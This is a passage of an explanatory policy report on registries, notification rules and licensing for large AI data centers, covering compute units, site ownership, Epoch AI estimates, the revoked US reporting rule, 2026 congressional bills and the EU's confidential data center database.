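# Registration and licensing of large AI data centers and compute clusters

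## What AI data centers are and what a registry of them would do

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models, along with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. The largest now have enough electrical capacity to supply a mid-sized city. Several governments, legislators and researchers propose that operators list sites above a certain size in an official registry, and some would also require a license. Much of the dispute is about physical questions, such as where one site ends and the next begins, or whose chips are inside it.

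### From chip to campus

The smallest piece of an AI data center is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. An advanced chip can draw up to 1,000 watts at full load, roughly four times as much as the general-purpose processor in an ordinary data center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. All of that electricity becomes heat, and the cooling system needs more electricity to remove the heat.

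AI chips are installed in servers. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical H100 server holds eight of the chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly ships in racks of 72 GPUs, with one ordinary processor for every two GPUs, according to the database's *Methodology*.

A compute cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network that can work together on one job, such as training a large model. Engineers split the data and calculations across many chips, which exchange data during training. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes this as parallel computing. This is why developers want many chips in one place rather than scattered. A cluster may fill part of a building, a whole building, or several buildings.

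The building that houses the cluster has cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of sites estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, has a capacity of about 147 megawatts (MW), including cooling.

Whether such a campus counts as one facility or eight depends on the definition. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other (under 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run AI hardware, even if they are not networked together. That definition suits a research database, but a statute would need its own aggregation rule to specify when several buildings, clusters or owners count as one facility.

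The definition of "data center" in US law is far too broad for a registry of AI data centers. The definition, in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States reportedly has more than 5,000 data centers in operation, and many of them do only routine work such as hosting websites and email.

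### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the rated speed of an H100 chip as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15, on 8-bit numbers. One chip running at that speed for a full day would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

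Since sites hold different chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. For N chips that each have a peak 8-bit rate of r:

H100-equivalents = N × r / (1.979 × 10^15)

Google's TPUv7, for instance, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses rated speeds, and Epoch AI warns that actual performance can differ.

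US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers. Halving the bit length usually doubles the rate, so the product stays the same. For most chips, the choice between the two measures therefore makes little difference.

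Installed IT power is the electrical demand of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overhead. A chip that draws 1,000 watts accounts for about 1,740 watts of IT power once its share of the server, the network and other computing equipment is included, using the factor that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Cooling and the rest of the building multiply that figure by 1.2 at the sites of the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, bringing the total to between roughly 2,100 and 2,400 watts. A megawatt figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers the chips, the IT equipment or the whole site. A data center with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 of these 1,000-watt chips.

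Both figures describe capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

### Owner, operator, tenant, customer

In the simplest case, one company owns, operates and uses the data center. Meta, for example, owns its Prometheus data center and is its only listed user. More often these roles are split, and four or more parties can be involved. One company owns the building, and an operator runs it, supplying space, power and cooling. In an arrangement called colocation, a tenant installs its own servers in the operator's building. The tenant may itself be a cloud company that rents out computing time to customers over the internet.

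The developer, owner and user of a data center can be three different companies. The Sines campus in Portugal is named after its developer, Start Campus, but a table published by Epoch AI lists the cloud company Nscale as the owner and Microsoft as the user. The owner and user can also be competitors. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, and the only user listed in the table is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

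Two of the most important developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But ownership does not show who uses the hardware. Google rents much of its capacity to other firms or gives it to parts of its business other than its research laboratory, Google DeepMind. Outsiders can only estimate the split, and the estimate for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

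The operator knows the data center's address and its power in megawatts, the tenant knows which chips are in the racks, and the customer knows what the chips are computing. A registry rule that binds only the operator may therefore yield only what the operator knows.

### How large the sites are

The five largest AI data centers by IT power at the end of November 2026, as Epoch AI estimates them, were these:

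| Site | Owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

(Cursor makes a programming tool. Information on the sites' users comes from Epoch AI's separate site-by-site table.) The sites rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Abilene has about 210 MW less power than New Carlisle but about 200,000 more H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computing per watt.

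Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Where nothing better is available, its staff count the fans on the cooling equipment to infer the power. The result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Colossus 2 means a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW.

They also go out of date quickly. In early November Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Within the month the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 MW. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin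 should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 if the plans hold. If operators updated their registry entries only once a year, the entries would often be badly out of date.

Beyond the top five, Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is about 11 GW. Most of the tracked sites are in the United States. This may be the best public list, but on December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

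Chipmakers do not consistently disclose their sales, so the total stock of AI chips has to be estimated. Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, has disclosed the most. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025, so the totals for late 2026 are surely much higher.

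### Why regulators look at buildings

Someone who wants to oversee advanced AI could monitor the models, the data, the people or the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to prefer the hardware. Developers of the most capable models depend on it, and the computing used to train those models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Hardware is physical, so a government can count it and deny access to it, whereas anyone can copy code and data. Few organizations control it, starting with chip production, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

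Serving a model to millions of people, like training one, takes a great deal of hardware, which needs land, cooling and a very large electrical connection. The available power supply limits how much computing a site can do, which is why the Congressional Research Service describes peak power as the main measure of a data center's size. Local authorities already have some information about a site's power, for instance when a company applies for an air quality permit for its backup generators.

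It is much harder to tell from the building what a data center is used for. Operators can run many jobs in parallel or divide a site among users, so a gigawatt of capacity is not evidence of a gigawatt training run. A developer can also rent capacity in another country. The Congressional Research Service describes reports that developers in countries under US export controls rented access to advanced chips in third countries from cloud companies there.

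Many people who want a list of data centers are concerned about electricity bills, water use and strain on the grid rather than dangerous models. Several bills in the US Congress define AI data centers partly by a power threshold, between 20 and 100 MW, and environmental effects are among the bills' main concerns. Officials also know little about these effects. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Energy Information Administration approached 50 facilities for a pilot survey of data center energy use and received 9 responses. A registry with a legal duty to report would require operators to respond.

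### Notification, registry, license and inspection

People often use these words as though they meant the same thing. Suppose a company plans a 300 MW campus.

A notification rule requires a company to tell officials about a particular event, such as the start of construction or a training run. Officials may learn of the event early enough to ask questions, but the company can proceed unless another law stops it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would check the notification before granting access. A notification that was accurate when it was sent can be useless two years later if the campus has tripled in size.

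A registry is a standing list of data centers, and operators must keep their entries current. Officials can use it to add up national capacity, see that a site has grown, find the responsible person in an emergency, and compare what operators report with utility records or chip sales. The registry alone does not let officials stop a data center, because registering does not require approval. The natural offenses are failing to register and registering false information.

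With a facility license, the company must wait for approval. Officials can refuse, attach conditions (on security, for example) and withdraw permission later. Licensing also gives them a registry, because they know whom they have licensed. A facility license is different from a developer license, which is what the UN Scientific Advisory Board has in mind. Under its system, AI companies would have to register before using large-scale computing, and the operator of the building would need no license of its own.

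An inspection regime gives officials, or inspectors they trust, the right to enter the campus and compare the equipment and records with what the company declared. Without some outside check, a registry contains whatever operators chose to report, and the Board is explicit that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of large-scale computing from establishing that there are no undeclared ones. The latter means accounting for all the use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Inspectors can visit every address in a registry, but to find a site that nobody declared they need evidence from other sources, such as whistleblowers or national intelligence.

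People disagree about which of these instruments to adopt and who should see the results. Some want a confidential registry for government use, while others want a public one. Some would require large facilities to hold a license. Others propose an international registry in which states declare their sites to one another. Still others would regulate the developers of AI models instead of the buildings, or would add no facility rules.

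## The case for a confidential government registry

The least demanding of these proposals is a registry that only the government can see, with no license needed to build or run a data center. Supporters argue that a government cannot plan for, protect or sensibly regulate data centers it cannot find. The United States came close to having such a registry in 2024, but the attempt failed.

### What officials could do with the list

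Governments know little about the data centers on their own territory. In September 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the industry was growing and how secure it was. NTIA's *Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024) relied on a commercial directory even for its count of US data centers. Epoch AI has better information on AI sites, but its list is incomplete and its figures are estimates, whereas an operator can read a site's power demand from its own meters.

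With exact figures and operators' plans for the coming months, officials could see which region will soon need another gigawatt of electricity, or how fast one company is pulling ahead of the others. They could also compare the total number of registered chips with chip sales. If chipmakers had sold a million chips in the country and the registered sites held 700,000, officials would know to ask about the other 300,000, although many might be in sites too small to register.

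The list would also help officials protect the sites. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that hackers can break into a common type of cooling controller. With a list, it could warn every data center that uses it. Without one, it could warn only the operators it already knows about. The largest cloud companies probably hear from the government already, so newer and lesser-known operators would benefit most.

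In an emergency, such as a fire or a grid failure, officials need to know who runs the building and what depends on it. A registry that listed only an address and a figure for computing power would not help much. Officials would also need a phone number that someone answers at any hour, the site's power demand, and how long its backup generators can run.

Finally, a registry would make later rules easier to write. Legislators who set a threshold for a security standard, for example, now have to guess how many sites it would cover. With a registry, they could count the sites, and they would know whom to notify once the standard took effect.

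Operators should be more willing to answer fully if the registry is confidential. Companies treat their expansion plans as trade secrets, and a public list could help thieves and saboteurs find the most valuable sites. Whether a government could keep the list secret is a separate problem. The drawback of confidentiality is that only officials could notice errors in the registry. If it were public, a local reporter might notice that a large campus was missing.

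### The American attempt

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of powerful models and from any company, individual or organization that would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The cluster reports had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed.

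The word "possess" matters because many parties can share one data center. A cloud company that installs its own servers in a rented building possesses the cluster, and its landlord arguably does not. The drafters therefore put the duty on the party most likely to know what chips are in the racks. The cluster provision did not cover customers who rent computing time, but another part of section 4.2 would have made US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

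The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority to demand the information. That 1950 law lets the president require reports from industry for national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. According to the department's later notice in the Federal Register (2024), the survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major compute providers answered too. It is therefore unclear whether BIS surveyed companies that owned a large cluster but trained no models of their own.

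That notice, dated September 11, 2024, proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reports. Suppose a cloud company planned in March to open a qualifying cluster in September. It would have to email BIS by April 15, because each quarterly notification would have to cover plans for the following six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to any follow-up questions. If it had nothing new to report after that, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

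As a design for a registry, this had two serious gaps. The topics that the draft regulation required BIS to ask about all concerned models: how companies trained them, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how the models did in safety tests, and other safety or security risks. The order had specifically demanded the location and computing power of clusters, but these appeared only in the notice's introduction. BIS could have asked about them, since the list of topics was open-ended, but the draft regulation didn't require it to.

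The other gap was in what triggered a report. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the draft regulation covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that bought a cluster and left it unchanged could therefore stop reporting after 21 months, even if the cluster was still running. The introduction to the notice describes a broader duty to keep filing for as long as the company met the reporting requirements, and to report any changes. BIS would have needed to clarify which version applied. On the narrower reading, the proposal was closer to a notification rule than to a registry, because officials could not have relied on it for an up-to-date list of clusters.

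The department's reasons for wanting the reports were also mostly about models. Although it wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to build powerful models, its other questions were whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on the models, whether hackers could steal or disable them, and whether adversaries could misuse them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the proposal would help officials understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". The cluster reports look like an addition to a rule about developers, so the episode is weak evidence that the US government saw much value in a list of facilities for its own sake.

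### Burden, secrecy and the end of the rule

The proposal would have cost little. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the industry would have spent about $1 million a year.

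BIS's estimate of "between zero and 15" is oddly imprecise for an agency that had already run a mandatory survey. BIS may have kept the range vague to protect the survey answers. If it did not know the number, that is a good argument for a registry.

To keep the information confidential, the department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing it. This protection is strong, but the president can lift it by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it. It also asked whether companies should report quarterly. Its draft told companies to email their notifications, which would reveal clusters they had not yet built.

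The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment. Agencies normally respond to comments when they publish a final rule, but this proposal seems never to have reached that stage, so the department's own questions about storage and frequency have no official answer.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revoking order appeared in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and a presidential letter to Congress that March, from the White House (2025), confirms the revocation. There is no sign that the U.S. Department of Commerce finalized or formally withdrew its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the department most likely dropped it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized,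 though its copy dates from November 2024. The rule is also absent from the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of a Commerce Department agenda that runs from July 2025. That summary covers only rules affecting trade, so the rule's absence is weak evidence.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports. The power to collect them came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order another survey without new legislation, provided that Congress keeps the act in force. But another president could revoke that order too, so a registry meant to last for decades needs a statute.

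### The British approach

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would bring data centers under the country's existing cybersecurity regulations for essential services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with at least 1 MW of IT power, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data center only for its own use. Parliament may have changed these figures since.

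One megawatt can power only about 570 of the 1,000-watt chips described earlier, so the bill would cover many sites that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Operators would also have to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours, but they would not need permission to operate. The regulator would learn who runs each site and how to reach them, which is what it needs for protection and emergencies, but not necessarily what chips are inside or who is using them. It would have to ask for more information to find out where the country's largest training runs could take place.

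### Whether visibility is worth having before there is a rule

Supporters of a registry often argue that governments should collect information now and decide later what to do with it. Recent work on AI developers uses some of the same reasoning. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues set out what the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the government to do before AI systems automate much of AI research. They are unsure whether the government should ever slow that research down, but they argue that it must prepare now to be able to do so effectively.

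In their transparency proposals, Fist and colleagues want AI developers to share information about the science behind AI progress, how well AI can automate research tasks, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and what values it trains its models to follow. These categories do not include the location or size of data centers. A confidential registry of facilities would supply almost none of the information they want, since two identical buildings could house very different research programs. Fist and colleagues also generally prefer public disclosure, and would reserve only some particularly sensitive information for the government. They would leave much of the disclosure voluntary and have Congress require it only for risk management and related matters, such as incident reports.

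They do, however, offer five criteria for policies that a government would be unlikely to regret, and these are useful for judging a registry. A registry would cost these companies little even if the risks never materialize, since 5,000 hours a year is trivial for them. It would hardly slow the spread of existing AI, because it forbids nothing. It need not put cautious companies at a disadvantage, provided that careless ones also report. It does worse on the criterion that a policy should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, because a large data center may only be answering customers' questions. Whether it meets the last criterion, that a policy should not create a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse, depends largely on the statute. A list that officials collect for defense planning could later help a government that wants to shut data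 centers down, so operators have reason to ask for legal limits on its use.

Another argument for a registry is that officials who wait for a crisis before they start counting may get the numbers too late. The American evidence on this is mixed. The government issued no final rule in the nearly 15 months between the order and its revocation, which suggests that a permanent reporting system takes longer to set up than a crisis would allow. But BIS sent out a mandatory survey in 88 days. If an emergency survey can go out that quickly, a standing registry is worth less than its supporters suggest. Its main advantage would be reaching companies that officials do not already know about, because officials can send a survey only to companies they have identified.

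The more serious difficulty is deciding what to ask and whom to ask, because different officials need different information. Grid planners need power demand and construction dates from the operator. A security agency needs contacts and equipment details. Officials watching for dangerous training runs need information about chips, networks and customers, much of which the operator may be unable to supply. The 2023 order covered existence, location and computing power, which would have been useful for measuring growth but of little use in an emergency.

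The case for a registry holds for a few facts whose uses are already clear: who runs a site and how to reach them, where it is, how much power it draws and roughly how much computing it contains. These are easy to report, and officials could use them for planning and protection even if no further rule followed. The case is much weaker for customer records or details of workloads, which are harder to collect and would do more damage if they leaked. A government also cannot tell which of these records it needs until it knows what rule they would serve.

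## The case for a public registry

A confidential registry would leave out many of the people who make decisions about data centers. County boards vote on whether to rezone farmland for them, state legislatures vote on tax breaks, and nearby residents decide whether to object. Supporters of a public registry argue that none of these people can judge a project while its size, owner, and power and water use are secret.

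No comprehensive system tracks what US data centers consume, according to *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms*, a recommendation from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. AI Now wants states to be able to stop projects that threaten their resources, but it also wants a federal system because a data center's effects cross state lines.

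Publishing developers' names and project sizes could also help grid planners spot duplicate requests for power. A developer that has not yet chosen a site might ask utilities in three states for 500 MW each, through three subsidiaries. Planners who don't know that the same company owns all three may prepare for 1,500 MW when the developer intends to build only 500 MW.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would create some form of reporting. The bills differ most in how much information they would make public.

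| Bill | Data centers covered | Reports | What the public would see | Referred to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 (Sanders, March) | AI sites, with a 20 MW test for some | Quarterly | A report on each site | Senate Commerce |
| S. 4213 (Durbin, March) | All sites of 25 MW or more | Annual | Regional totals | Senate Energy |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 (Beyer and Markey, June) | AI sites above 50 MW | Annual | Operators' reports, minus confidential business information | House Science and House Energy and Commerce; Senate Environment |
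| S. 5054 (Warner, July) | All sites of 25 MW or more | Annual | A report on each site | Senate Finance |

The most sweeping proposal is S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders. It would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws including federal review of AI products before release, protection for workers, and a right for communities to reject a data center. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, jobs and wages. They would also cover land and utility agreements and every financial vehicle involved in running the site, which could expose an owner hiding behind a shell company. To verify this information, the department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend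 on compliance.

S. 4214 has drafting problems. It requires the Secretary of Energy to report but does not require operators to file routinely, so the department would have to collect the facts site by site. The department must also certify in each report that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies, which it could not truthfully do for a site that had received a tax break.

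The June bills, S. 4727 (the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, 2026) and its House counterpart, H.R. 9183, would require operators to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The 2024 version would have made participation voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new version is still fairly gentle, since the EPA would have to seek corrective action first and could impose a penalty only if a report was six months late.

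A resident might also learn less from these reports than the sponsors intend. An operator would report on the impacts of its data centers, and the EPA would decide how detailed the reports must be. Unless the agency required separate figures for each site, a company with 20 campuses might publish one total for all of them.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) comes closest to an ordinary public registry. Operators would report each month's water and electricity use, peak demand, on-site generation, long-term power contracts and backup power, including the amount of fuel stored. The Energy Department and the EPA would publish the reports every year, with no exception for trade secrets. Nondisclosure agreements could not stop a utility or landlord from giving officials the required information. Officials could also ask the utility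 for its figures to check the operator's.

The penalties are also much heavier, at up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or filing a false report. A company that negligently missed a whole year could owe about $18 million. But the bill does not identify which federal agency would collect the money, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

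A bigger weakness is the treatment of data centers that serve both the federal government and private customers. They would report only what the White House budget office prescribed. The office would have to keep these reports as close as practicable to the ordinary ones, but it could exempt information to protect national security. Since the largest cloud companies sell computing to federal agencies, the exemption could cover information about some of the biggest AI sites.

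Warner's reports would also arrive too late for many local decisions. The operator of a new data center would first report 180 days before opening, long after the zoning vote. Senator Richard Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4213) would address this better by requiring anyone seeking to build a large data center to give the state projections of its energy and water use for its first five years. Local governments could see those projections on request, but residents would have to rely on their local government to share them, since the federal report would contain only regional totals.

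None of these bills appears to have left committee. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's proposals were unlikely to pass in their current form before then. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats, who sponsor most of them, will control the House. Passage would still not be easy. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for grid upgrades, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

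### State clearinghouses

States could publish much of this information without waiting for Congress. The AI Now Institute's *Establish a Statewide Clearinghouse* recommends that each state run a public website covering every data center within its borders. Large electricity customers would report their energy and water use monthly. Data centers would also report noise studies, tax incentives, wages, local hiring and community spending. A fee on owners or operators would pay for the website. Monthly figures are especially important for water, because an annual total can hide a dry August in which one campus used a large share of a town's supply.

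AI Now cites two bills as models. One, introduced in Virginia in 2025, would have set up a clearinghouse funded by developers. The other, California's AB 1577, would make permits conditional on monthly reports to a state agency covering energy, water, waste heat and on-site generation. Tying reports to permits may work better than fines, since a developer cannot build without the permit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills in September 2026, but it is unclear whether AB 1577 was among them.

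A state system would leave gaps wherever a legislature declined to act, and developers could choose sites with that in mind. For grid planners, the larger problem is that power networks often span several states, so planners would have to combine figures from different websites, possibly with different definitions.

### The European database

The European Union already collects the kind of information that the American bills would require, and from much smaller sites, but it keeps almost all of the site-level data secret. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year, either to a European database or through a national platform. The reports cover energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic, according to EUDCA, the European data center industry's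 association.

The public sees only broad national figures. A 2024 regulation requires the European Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law to hide data centres’*, traced that clause to comments from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission's first draft already called for publishing the data in aggregate. The companies' version also classified everything about individual sites as commercially confidential so that people could not obtain it through freedom of information requests. The Commission adopted this version almost word for word.

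Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the confidentiality clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause, as Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

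Commission officials also worried that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public, according to Schmidt and Joyner's sources. But even with the promise of secrecy, only about 770 data centers filed in the first round, roughly 36 percent of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

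This weakens the argument that operators will answer fully if the registry is confidential, but does not refute it, since publicity might have reduced the response further. Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data, as Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* explains, and neither confidentiality nor publicity would have fixed that quickly.

Experience in the Netherlands gives some evidence for publication, since an outside group found a gap in the country's data center reports only because they were public. The country published the reports it received in 2024, and the Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory group, noticed that they covered only 80 facilities. The Dutch trade association counted 128 data centers in the country, and a commercial directory listed 296. Some of the missing facilities may have been below the reporting threshold, so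 the gap does not prove that their operators broke the law.

The EU will soon publish somewhat more. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission released its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), under which the database will issue a public label for each reporting site. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). Parliament and the EU's member governments had two months to object, and in early November the labels were still expected on time, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026).

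Each label will grade a site on power usage effectiveness, the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A score of 1.15 or less earns an A, and anything above 1.9 earns a G, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings and Consults on Minimum Performance* (2026). The label will also grade water efficiency and show the site's energy sources. These grades will help customers compare data centers, but they will be less useful to a town worried about its grid, because a 1 MW site and a 500 MW site can both earn an A.

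### Trade secrets and cost

The AI Now Institute reports that developers and operators defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure could tip off competitors, threaten national security and affect negotiations over tax incentives. The last is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, because a county that does not know what its neighbors offered may give away more than it needs to.

The argument about competitors is stronger for some facts than for others. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimates already give rivals a rough idea of the largest sites, so publishing those sites' location and peak demand would reveal little. Monthly electricity use is more sensitive because it shows how busy a site is. Warner's bill would also make public the length and size of power contracts, and a rival could use these to work out how fast the company can expand. The June bills would protect such information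 through the exemption for confidential business information in the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on access to government records. Operators would probably try to apply that exemption too broadly, but it is a better starting point than the EU's blanket rule. The national security objection to publishing details of backup power and fuel is more serious, because those details could help a saboteur.

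An operator of a 25 MW site should already have most of the energy and water figures it would need to report, but the legal work is harder. King & Spalding advises companies to settle who holds each piece of data and to rewrite leases, utility contracts and financing documents so that the parties can disclose it. The firm also points out that Warner's bill would penalize negligence even though new sites must estimate their first year's consumption.

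Other objections concern what governments do with the information. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, criticizes a separate part of Warner's bill that would deny a tax break to many AI data centers, warning that it would complicate the tax code and could drive investment abroad. In Europe, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains that the rating scheme ignores engineering and geography (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). Climate does affect how much cooling a site needs, so a low grade may partly reflect the weather, which is a reason to publish the climate next to the grade.

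### What the registries would reveal about AI development

Someone worried about dangerous AI would learn where many large sites are, who runs them and how much power they draw. The 180-day notice in Warner's bill might be the most useful part, since it would reveal a new campus before it opened. But none of the American bills specifically requires operators to list their chips, name the customers using them or report large training runs. The findings in S. 4214 quote a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but the bill would have the Energy Department report on noise and wages.

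Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since some chips do much more computing per watt than others. The June bills would allow a better estimate, because they would require the EPA to include performance per watt in its reporting guidelines. Multiplying that figure by a site's IT power could give its approximate computing capacity, if the agency chose a suitable measure and operators did not succeed in keeping the figure confidential. The EU already collects data on server capacity, but the confidentiality clause prevents it from publishing the data for individual sites.

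The figures would also be old, because Warner's bill would let an operator report its January 2027 electricity use as late as December 31, 2028. At the pace Epoch AI has measured since mid-2024, the power of the largest site would grow about fivefold in that time. Annual reports can show a trend in water use, but they come too late to give warning of a training run that finished a year earlier.

Warner covers dangerous models in a separate bill, S. 5061. According to King & Spalding, the bill would require developers to register their most capable models and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. It defines those models by what they can do and sets no fixed computing threshold.

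## The case for licensing large compute facilities

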